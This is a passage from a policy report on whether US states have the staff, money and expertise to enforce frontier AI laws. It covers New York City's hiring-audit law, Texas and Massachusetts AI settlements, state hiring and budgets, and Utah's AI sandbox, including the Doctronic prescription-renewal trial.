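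In its filing, a business will identify itself and state how many assessments it did and what categories of personal information they covered. An executive must also attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out the assessments. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full assessments, and the business then has 30 days to hand them over.

Agency staff could check from the filings alone whether a company claims to have done its assessments. To judge an assessment's quality, they would have to ask the company for it, and a list of data categories gives them little basis for choosing which companies to ask. Cal OES is already entitled to summaries of frontier developers' findings on the risks of using their own models internally, so frontier reviewers may get practice in reading risk analyses before consumer reviewers do.

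California's separate rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid the rules by having the tool's output reviewed by someone who understands it and has the authority to change the decision. That may be good for job applicants, but it will also leave regulators fewer systems to examine.

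### New York City's hiring law

New York City has regulated AI hiring tools under Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must tell candidates about it, hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

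*Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

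Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the usual warning level. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or stopped using it, and the public would never have seen the audit.

This problem should be smaller for frontier AI laws, because only a few companies train models with that much computing power and most of them are well known. If one of them didn't publish a safety framework, journalists would probably notice within days.

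The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review in December 2025 of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors interviewed staff at the department, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and read the department's procedures. They also called the city's 311 information line posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed.

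The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who performed them, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the required information. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation, so fewer than 17 may have been at fault, and the city hasn't confirmed the violations.

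Even so, this is the closest available comparison to two teams reviewing the same documents, and their findings differ greatly. If all 17 were real violations and included the city's one finding, the city caught about 6% of them.

The department acknowledged that it had limited technical ability. It had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department didn't consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. The department had also written an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but didn't use it.

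A lack of AI experts does not explain all of this. The Comptroller's office audits government agencies of every kind, and its staff found most of the potential violations in material the city had already looked at. An ordinary reviewer with a good checklist and enough time could probably have found many of them, particularly a missing posting or an auditor with a conflict of interest. The problems with data and methods more likely required a specialist, and the city had specialists it could have called.

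The complaint system failed at a more basic level, because three-quarters of the test calls to 311 never reached the department. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. California and Illinois will use existing hotlines for tips about frontier developers, and those hotlines could fail in the same way.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Consumer agencies normally choose what to work on this way, and it makes sense when a shop won't give refunds, because the customer knows about the problem. But a job applicant usually doesn't know why software rejected an application, and there may be nobody able to complain about a weak safeguard in a frontier model until someone gets past it.

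The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, strengthen its reviews of bias audits and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors found.

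Other governments have not widely copied New York City's audit requirement. Connecticut modelled part of a new law, SB 5, on the city's law, but that part, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to give people notices and does not require bias audits. Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI since January 2026, but by mid-June its human rights department had postponed the rules on how to disclose it. Enforcers who mostly check notices won't learn much about how to judge tests of AI systems.

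### Texas and the hospital software

Texas's 2024 case against the healthcare company Pieces Technologies is closer to a frontier case because it was about a claim of accuracy. Frankel and colleagues use it to show that attorneys general can act without AI statutes. Pieces sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a claim that the software almost never made up something that could seriously mislead a doctor or nurse.

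The attorney general, Ken Paxton, said this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. His office didn't publish its own estimate of the error rate or describe testing the software on patient records itself. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

An investigator could have found good reason to doubt the claim without running the software. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A company might use other software for most of the checking, but then the investigator can ask how many errors that software misses.

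So the lawyers could press Pieces on how it got its number without knowing the right one, and the settlement didn't establish one. Pieces agreed that if it advertised such metrics, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance. It also had to tell customers about the product's limitations and known harmful uses. The terms last five years, and Pieces paid no penalty.

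Texas therefore left the technical work to the company or to an auditor the company chose. Supporters of independent verification organizations want the same division of labour for frontier models. Both arrangements have the same weakness, because someone still has to notice if the explanation or audit is poor.

### Massachusetts and the student lender

Massachusetts's case against Earnest Operations, the student lender that paid $2.5 million in 2025, needed more analysis. Earnest's model counted colleges' default rates, so two people with identical incomes and credit histories could get different results if past students at one person's college had defaulted more often. If Black and Hispanic applicants more often attended colleges with high default rates, the model would put them at a disadvantage without using race.

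An experienced fair-lending lawyer could spot that risk in a list of the model's inputs. It is harder to show that the disadvantage was real. Lenders generally may not ask student borrowers about their race, so analysts usually estimate it from surnames and addresses before comparing approval rates. The state alleged that the variable affected both approvals and loan terms but didn't publish its calculations, so outsiders can't tell how much of this analysis its own staff did.

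The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory effects. An investigator can establish that without statistics, by asking for the test results and getting none. The state further objected to a rule that had automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status, a problem an investigator could find by reading the rule.

Earnest denied the allegations. The settlement requires it to set up a system for governing its AI models, run the missing tests for unfair lending outcomes, assess the models' risks and report to the attorney general on its compliance. If the attorney general's staff read those reports closely, Massachusetts may now be getting better practice in reviewing an AI developer's tests than any state with an impact-assessment law.

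### How much capacity there is to transfer

Supporters of specialist bodies can argue that this record shows very little enforcement capacity. Colorado's assessments never arrived, and Connecticut has published no case that depended on an assessment. New York City's reviewers missed most of what the Comptroller's auditors found, even though they were reviewing tables of impact ratios, which are fairly simple and easier to review than a safety framework.

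Supporters of existing enforcers can answer that attorneys general got results from Pieces and Earnest anyway. New York City's consumer department is also not representative of large attorney general's offices, which have more experience with complex litigation. And lawyers don't always need to understand a system to catch a company lying about it. In May 2026, for example, Pennsylvania sought an injunction against an AI company whose chatbot had allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist, according to Frankel and colleagues. The main evidence for such a claim is what the chatbot wrote.

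Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different jobs. There is fairly good evidence that states can sue successfully, but only weak evidence that they can read through many technical documents and identify the company worth suing. A state with a frontier AI law needs to do both.

The settlements are also weaker evidence than court victories would be. Neither company made the state prove its technical claims in court, and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of litigation. No one knows how many misleading accuracy claims or biased models the two offices missed. A frontier developer could afford to litigate for years. It might still pay a $1 million penalty to end a case, but it would have a strong reason to fight if a finding that it had misled the public about safety could help others sue it.

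Some frontier violations would resemble these two cases. A state could handle a developer that skipped a promised test much as Massachusetts handled Earnest's missing tests. If a developer claimed its safeguards failed less than once in a million attempts, the state could ask how many attempts it had made, as an investigator could have asked Pieces about its summaries.

It would be much harder to catch a developer that runs a real test and reports the result accurately but draws too strong a conclusion from it. The documents would all exist and agree with one another, and the number would be properly calculated. The state would also have to overcome the good-faith defence, and neither Texas nor Massachusetts had to do anything like that.

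## Whom the states have hired and what they can pay

States have begun hiring technical staff, but they recruited most of the early hires for privacy cases, and their frontier AI jobs pay far less than jobs at AI companies.

### Technologists for privacy cases

By June 2025 at least six states were hiring technologists to help investigate how companies handle personal data: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. Bloomberg Government reported that attorneys general were also hiring investigators, litigators, privacy analysts and auditors. Some recruits came from the federal government and large technology companies, and some had been chief privacy officers.

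That figure counts states, so an office with one technologist counts the same as an office with ten. Some states were also paying for the new staff from budgets that other lawsuits had already stretched.

Oregon copied the idea from federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which opened an Office of Technology in 2023. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice said a technical expert can help lawyers judge whether a company could produce what they request. This help should carry over well to frontier cases, where a lawyer who demands "all test results" from a developer might receive millions of automated logs and still miss the most important evaluation.

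In April 2025 the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon, together with California's privacy agency, agreed to share information, resources and staff for privacy enforcement. New York and Illinois, the other two states with frontier AI laws, were not in the group. California could probably borrow staff who can trace data through an app, but the agreement gives it no obvious source of people who can test a frontier model.

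### California's AI program

California Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026). In that interview, he mostly described harms to consumers, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people.

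Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 69, would have required a program like this. The attorney general's department, the California Department of Justice, estimated that it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year once the program was running, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The department told legislators that it couldn't start without new money. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69*.

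Governor Newsom's 2026–27 budget made a smaller request and divided it by statute. The figures below are the governor's requests, as reported in the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) and the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In March and April, committee staff recommended holding the requests open.

| Law | Office | New positions | First-year cost | Source of money |
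|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier developers) | Department of Justice | 8 | $2,204,000 | General Fund |
| SB 53 (frontier developers) | Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | General Fund |
| AB 853 (labels on AI-made content) | Department of Justice | 4 | $1,210,000 | Consumer penalties |
| AB 56 (social media warnings) | Department of Justice | 2 | $595,000 | Consumer penalties |

The Department of Justice's 14 positions are half of the 28 it had wanted for SB 69. Eight of them are for SB 53, the frontier law, so at least on paper California planned to give that law its own enforcement staff rather than rely on its consumer lawyers' spare time.

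Those eight people would review whistleblower complaints, write a yearly report to legislators and enforce the law. The department said it would also need outside consultants "with deep technical expertise", at about $250,000, so it evidently didn't expect its new staff to do the hardest technical work.

A separate staffing request for online gambling cases gives a rough idea of what eight people can do. The department asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary, and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle three to five cases at a time, but only if they did nothing else and frontier developers fought no harder than gambling operators.

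The most useful evidence may be the department's explanation for its request under AB 853, a consumer law that requires companies to disclose when AI has made or altered an image, video or recording. The department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate these disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices on the scale the law requires. It had a reason to describe itself as unprepared, since it was asking for money. But if its statement is even roughly true, California was building its consumer AI capacity and its frontier capacity at the same time, and had little consumer capacity to transfer to frontier oversight.

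The proposed budget would give Cal OES, the emergency agency, two positions to set up its reporting channels. Two people can run a portal and notice a missing filing, but they could hardly also study every developer's quarterly risk summary in depth without help from the agency's cybersecurity centre. Legislators had changed SB 53 so late that the original cost estimates left out Cal OES.

### What the job advertisements asked for

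A recruitment post that circulated in March 2026 listed three openings: a technical adviser and a technology lawyer for California's attorney general, and a deputy director to run the team implementing New York's RAISE Act. The table compares the pay listed in the post with the pay for comparable state jobs.

| Job | Yearly pay | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser, California attorney general | $114,000–$153,000 | Three years of technical work after college |
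| Technology lawyer, California attorney general | $144,000–$193,000 | Licence to practise law in California |
| Chief AI engineer, California Office of Data and Innovation | $174,732–$194,892 | Ability to build AI applications for the state |
| Internet and technology lawyer, New York attorney general (2025) | $83,594–$178,463 | Experience in information technology and consumer protection law |
| Deputy director for the RAISE Act, New York | $172,787–$213,995 | Ten years of relevant work, three of them in technology |
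| Assistant directors for the RAISE Act, New York | $127,507–$160,911 | Ten years of relevant work, three of them in AI or technology |

California offered the lawyer about a quarter more than the technical adviser at both the bottom and the top of the salary range. It also advertised for an engineer to build the state's own AI tools, and the salary in that advertisement, the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Chief AI Engineer*, starts about $22,000 above the technical adviser's maximum.

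The requirement for the adviser was also low enough that a good web developer could meet it without ever having tested a language model. The hiring process may have been a bigger obstacle, because the post warned that the state's online form might automatically reject qualified people and advised applicants to count the years spent on a PhD.

The California Department of Justice (2026) advertised for technology lawyers in its Consumer Protection Section on 11 March. The advertisement listed no pay and didn't mention SB 53 or catastrophic risk. The work could include predatory lending, student loans, tenants' rights, online safety, algorithmic discrimination and AI. If the lawyers who enforce SB 53 sit in this section, they could easily spend most of a year on other work.

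New York's frontier AI jobs have narrower duties. The New York State Department of Financial Services advertised for a *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, who would manage AI experts, analysts and project managers and coordinate the review of developers' filings. The copy of the advertisement shows no salary, but the figure given for the post is probably right, because the department has offered exactly the same range for another senior job.

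In August the department advertised for two assistant directors to work under the deputy. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) calls for three years in roles involving AI. The department's *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) accepts three years in any technology role. Both require "demonstrated knowledge" of AI systems, but neither requires experience testing models or assessing catastrophic risks.

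These are management jobs, so the requirements are reasonable if the AI experts who report to them have that experience. The advertisements don't give the number of experts or their pay. They rule out sponsoring work visas, which excludes some foreign AI researchers. Applications closed on 17 September, 15 weeks before the law takes effect. Each appointment needs approval from the governor's appointments office and the state's budget division.

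New York's attorney general recruits separately, and in July 2025 was hiring lawyers for the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology (Office of the New York State Attorney General, *Assistant Attorneys General*, 2025). The top of the salary range was higher than for the RAISE assistant directors, but the bottom was much lower.

Some state employees with AI in their job titles don't enforce the law. The Office of the New York State Attorney General also has an AI and Data Science Unit, which advertised for a manager to develop or adopt AI tools for the office. The manager might help investigators search large numbers of documents, but wouldn't normally judge whether a developer had tested its model properly.

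StateScoop reports that in a November 2026 survey of state chief information officers, who run their governments' computer systems, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. At least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives. The survey is about governments' own use of AI, so it can't show whether attorneys general have enough investigators, but it suggests that enforcement offices will have trouble borrowing AI staff from elsewhere in state government.

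### How much money New York's frontier office has

The March post put the budget of New York's frontier office at $9 million. State budget documents suggest this figure was too high or soon out of date.

The RAISE team belongs to a larger new body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is supposed to be the state's central authority on digital safety. Governor Kathy Hochul requested $21.2 million for DIGIT, but legislators approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. If the RAISE team's share of the request was $9 million, a proportional cut would leave the team about $4.4 million, while sparing the team entirely would leave the rest of DIGIT only $1.4 million.

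California's request for the Department of Justice comes to about $244,000 per position, assuming the total includes the $250,000 for consultants. At that cost per position, $4.4 million would pay for 18 people in New York and $9 million would pay for 36. Either team would be much larger than the ten people California requested for SB 53.

New York's Department of Financial Services has built a specialist team before. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that the department had tripled the staff regulating virtual currency companies over about four years. The team issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. Asrow led that work and was running the whole department by the time of the hearing, so her account is not neutral, but it is decent evidence that the department can recruit for a technical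 field that was new to it. However, the department could hire virtual currency staff from banks and payment companies as well as from virtual currency companies, while far fewer employers train people to evaluate frontier models.

### Federal, foreign and company pay

The March post described New York's supposed $9 million as not much less than the budget of CAISI, the federal testing body. If the team actually has $4.4 million, its budget is not close to CAISI's. CAISI's budget would also be far larger than New York's if Congress passed the draft bill that would authorize $100 million a year for it.

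Britain spends much more. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had about £66 million a year and advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $85,000 to $190,000). The top of that range is well above what California offered its technical adviser. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the total overstates its capacity to test models.

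AI companies pay more than any of these bodies. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000, plus shares, for a head of preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks. The salary alone is more than two and a half times the top salary for New York's deputy director.

States can't compete with these salaries, but some people prefer public service or want to influence how the first frontier laws work. A team of eight or ten can do well with a few such recruits, though it can also lose much of its expertise when one of them leaves.

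### Would sharing make specialists affordable?

One argument for combining consumer and frontier work in a single unit is that a state could hire specialists whom frontier work alone wouldn't keep busy. There are few frontier developers, and months may pass between serious incidents. The same engineer could examine a children's chatbot one month and a frontier developer's test logs the next.

California's figures allow an estimate of how much work would justify hiring a specialist. For the social media law, the department expects expert witnesses to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, the $244,000 a year that an employee costs would buy 244 to 488 hours of an outside expert's time, or about six to twelve weeks of full-time work. A state that needs a specialist for longer than that each year would save money by hiring one, even if the specialist had nothing to do for the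 rest of the year.

The estimate is rough, because $244,000 is an average that covers lawyers and probably support staff, and the best experts may refuse a state salary. It still suggests that the argument for sharing staff is weaker than it first seems when the state needs someone regularly. A specialist office could afford to employ an engineer who had only three or four months of frontier work a year, if legislators were willing to pay for the idle time. They may not be, and a good engineer with little to do would probably leave. Consumer cases would help with both problems by filling some of that time.

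Sharing staff between consumer and frontier work helps much less with expertise that consumer cases never need, such as virology. It makes more sense for states to share a virologist with each other. If California, New York and Illinois each had five weeks of biosecurity work a year, none could justify a full-time hire alone, but their combined 15 weeks would exceed the break-even point even at the lower hourly rate. They could use the 2025 privacy agreement as a model, though they would have to settle who may see each state's confidential reports.

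The claim is probably right about engineers who understand language models in general, but mostly wrong about weapons experts. The $250,000 that California requested for consultants would buy 250 to 500 hours at the department's rates for the social media law. That might be enough for one false-statement case about a biological risk, but probably not for two.

### Which cases would lose staff?

The opposite worry is that a shared unit will neglect one of its jobs because the other takes up its time. A suit against a frontier developer could occupy a state's few technologists for years while complaints about lenders and chatbots pile up. Or consumer cases could keep them so busy that nobody reads the safety frameworks.

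Consumer work seems more likely to take up staff time in an ordinary month, because voters notice it more. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Reuters that harm from AI and social media is "the consumer protection fight of our time", and spoke of its effect on children. An elected official who sees the field this way will find it hard to move an engineer from a case about a child's death to a review of a developer's evaluation methods.

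A serious frontier incident would reverse the pressure. Bonta's suit against OpenAI is the first chance to see how many people such a case needs and where they come from.

Separate budgets would partly protect consumer enforcement, because frontier work wouldn't directly use its money. Under Newsom's proposal, SB 53 enforcement would use the state's General Fund, while the two consumer laws would use a fund that holds penalties from consumer cases. But the penalty fund was running low because it had lent the General Fund $280 million over two years. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reported that its balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state expected to repay the loans around 2027–28. If repayment is late, consumer AI jobs could be at risk even if SB 53 takes no staff time away from consumer work.

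Lawsuits against the federal government may take up more of a state's enforcement resources than either kind of AI work. California's Department of Justice spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on matters connected with the current federal administration in the year to June 2025, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee. At 1,800 hours per person a year, that is about 51 full-time people, compared with the eight requested for SB 53. Most of those hours were probably worked by lawyers who wouldn't be assigned to an AI case. But the attorney general has one budget and one group of senior managers, so federal lawsuits could be the main competitor for the money and management time that both frontier and consumer AI cases need.

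The department evidently records how its staff spend their time, or it couldn't have counted those hours. It could settle much of this dispute by publishing four figures every quarter:

- the hours that lawyers and technologists each spend on consumer AI cases, frontier cases and everything else;
- the number of weeks each technical job stays vacant, and how many candidates turn it down over pay;
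- the hours it buys from outside experts, by subject;
- the time from opening a consumer AI investigation to closing it.

If technologists spent fewer hours on consumer work once a frontier case began, and consumer investigations then took longer, the worry about frontier cases would be justified. If frontier hours stayed near zero while the eight SB 53 employees worked on chatbots and lending, consumer work would be taking up the new capacity. If a unit's technologists moved to a frontier incident within days and returned afterwards, with little delay to consumer cases, that would be good evidence for sharing staff between the two.

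New York could offer a useful comparison from January 2027, because the RAISE team's advertised duties are all frontier work, while ASSET, the attorney general's AI unit, will do both consumer and frontier work. If the RAISE team's experts have little to do between filings and ASSET's stay busy, the argument about keeping specialists occupied would look much stronger. The comparison would also need a measure of quality, such as how many real problems each group finds, because busy engineers may read frontier reports too quickly.

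## Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

Utah's AI specialists negotiate with companies that want to use AI in ways state rules don't allow, let some of them try it, and study the results. California and New York advertised different jobs for their specialists. Utah's approach may be able to teach a state how to judge AI systems without waiting for lawsuits.

The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. The office studies how people in Utah use AI, recommends changes to the law, and signs "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax a rule for one company for a limited time. StateScoop's *Utah partnered with a nonprofit to boost its AI governance* describes the office as one of the few state agencies that work solely on AI governance.

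### Powers, staff and money

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) gives the office no power to subpoena documents or fine anyone. The office can't relax a rule by itself, because the head of the agency that regulates the activity, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign the agreement. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the company has to follow the same rules as everyone else. Complaints about deceptive business practices go to the Division of Consumer Protection, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

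Zach Boyd, a mathematics professor at Brigham Young University, heads the office. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee its best-known trial. The office relies heavily on volunteers and partners for other expertise. According to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, Boyd said it had been "shockingly easy" to get advice, which saves the state the cost of hiring outside experts.

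The office may soon have more proposals than it can review. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, the office asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. A company that gets past the first stage submits a second proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more. If half of the 40 got that far, reviewers would have 400 to 1,000 pages or more to read.

The office's statute is due to lapse on 1 July 2027, according to the electronic copy of the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or HB 320. The bill requires the office to audit participants regularly but provides no money. It also lets the office extend an agreement twice, for up to three years in all, so some agreements could outlast the office unless legislators renew it.

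### The Doctronic trial

Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional's authorization. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take action against the company for letting the chatbot do this. It made a similar promise to Doctronic's doctors, who could otherwise face action for putting their names on prescriptions the AI had approved.

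The state also relaxed some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It didn't relax privacy or cybersecurity law, and patients can still sue.

The AI can only renew existing prescriptions for drugs on an approved list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The original list had 192 medications, according to Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The AI can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

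Every month, Doctronic must tell the office:

- how many requests the AI accepted and denied;
- how many of those decisions a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed;
- what users complained about, and what trends the company's doctors noticed;
- what happened in a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with names removed.

If Doctronic learns that a renewal has harmed a patient, it must also report the harm. A patient who has a bad reaction may well tell a family doctor or go to an emergency room instead of telling Doctronic, so the company could follow this rule and still leave some harm unreported.

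The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the trial's three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample.

Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions to qualify for the second phase. That averages little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, and the AI could have advanced without ever renewing some of them. The office later required 250 for each group of medications. This is an improvement, but even 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true rate of serious errors as high as about 1.2%.

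After about three months, the office reported that it had received two monthly reports and heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In the slides for the medical board, it said that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other and the AI tended to be too cautious.

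Most of this evidence came from Doctronic. The company's application included a study, co-written by its chief executive, that found the AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. The office has since arranged for third parties to validate the company's data, and says it verifies the key figures itself.

An outside team also tested the system by attacking it and found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Focusing on typical users is reasonable for a refill service, but it would be wrong when judging whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon, because that risk comes from atypical users.

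The state's own medical advisers objected most strongly to the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, sided with the board.

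The office now takes new proposals to independent clinicians and a working group of the medical board. It has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. The first agreement was due to end in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running on 1 December.

### Other trials and what came of them

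The office's first agreement was with ElizaChat, whose app lets teenagers talk to an AI about their mental wellness. According to the office's *ElizaChat*, the company could introduce the app in stages in participating school districts, and it shared data with the state. Another agreement covers Dentacor, whose AI helps diagnose certain dental conditions. More recently, the office has let Nolla Health's AI diagnose and treat mild acne. At first, two doctors must approve each of the AI's prescriptions.

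The office seems to have become more precise about what a company has to prove. Legion Health's AI, which also renews prescriptions, must agree with doctors in more than 98% of its first 250 cases (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine), according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

HB 320 added a second kind of contract, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the company, the office and the relevant agency agree on how an existing law applies to an AI product. For example, a rule might require a professional to "supervise" a task without making clear whether reading a daily log of an AI's decisions counts. The agreement can settle that question for one company without suspending the rule.

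Joint interpretations could be useful for frontier AI laws, which are vague in places. A developer could learn in advance, without a lawsuit, what its safety framework must contain. The obvious risk is that a company will negotiate a generous reading for itself. Utah reduces that risk a little by publishing its agreements and limiting how long they last.

The office's studies have also led to legislation fairly quickly. It took up mental health chatbots as its first subject in July 2024, according to Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024). It studied how therapists used AI, published a 54-page letter of best practices and made recommendations to legislators, who passed HB 452 with the office's support in 2025. The law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal information.

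### Utah's frontier bill

In 2026 Utah legislators also considered HB 286, a frontier AI bill sponsored by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican. It would have required the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk and protecting children. The White House opposed the bill, and it had not become law when the session ended in March.

The office's statute doesn't require frontier developers to send it anything, so it has had no practice reading safety frameworks or risk reports. In September, Governor Spencer Cox asked Congress for mandatory reports of safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The state frontier laws cover similar subjects, but Cox wants a consistent national framework.

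### Would the office's experience help with frontier models?

Some of the office's capacity would transfer to frontier AI oversight. The office has experience examining AI products before the public uses them. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* says applicants must give the office a demonstration or a working copy to test and attack, and those using generative AI must also submit the test cases they ran themselves. The state frontier laws give officials no such access. The office has also had to choose which numbers a company should report every month, and it revised them when the first choice was poor. People with that experience could help Cal OES work out what makes a risk summary useful.

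Companies cooperate with Utah's AI office because they need something from the state. Doctronic, for example, couldn't lawfully let its AI renew prescriptions without the state's permission. A frontier developer doesn't need anything from the office to release a model in Utah, so the office lacks this leverage over it.

Legislators could let the office offer developers another incentive. Under its existing program, the office can agree to cap a company's penalties or allow time to fix violations. But the fines in the state frontier laws are so small that reducing them probably wouldn't persuade a developer to open its laboratory to the office. Protection from private lawsuits would be worth much more to developers, but it would also be much harder to justify.

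The office also studies applications, and its trials are safe only if those applications stay narrow. It can list the drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew, but nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for tasks as different as homework and hacking.

Phased trials work when the early mistakes are small and a doctor can correct them, so the office could not use them to learn about catastrophic risk. The office says it is less willing to test an AI use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, it should refuse to run a live trial of whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons work.

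The office may also be too close to the companies. Its mission includes "innovation-enabling regulatory relief", and the Utah Department of Commerce announced the Doctronic agreement as a "groundbreaking partnership". The department told the medical board it has no interest in any company's financial success, and there is no reason to doubt it. But officials who chose and promoted a trial will naturally hope it succeeds, which makes them less suited to deciding whether the company broke its promises.

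### The case for cooperation

Supporters of Utah's approach would say this closeness is why it works. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that a supervised trial lets the state measure where a tool helps and where it needs more safeguards. The trial also settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company chose Utah partly because its officials were collaborative and "really data-driven", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

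Companies may be more candid with an office that can't fine anyone. Doctronic gave the Utah office its analyses of cases in which doctors had disagreed with the AI. A company's lawyers would be much more nervous about volunteering such material to an attorney general who might use it in court. The office may therefore hear about problems earlier, and it can fix some of them with an amendment instead of a lawsuit.

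However, cooperation works least well with the companies that most need oversight, because a developer with something to hide can decline to negotiate or share only favorable results. Some authority still needs the power to demand the rest. The Utah office would therefore work better as a partner to an attorney general than as a replacement, provided that developers knew in advance which of their disclosures the attorney general would see.

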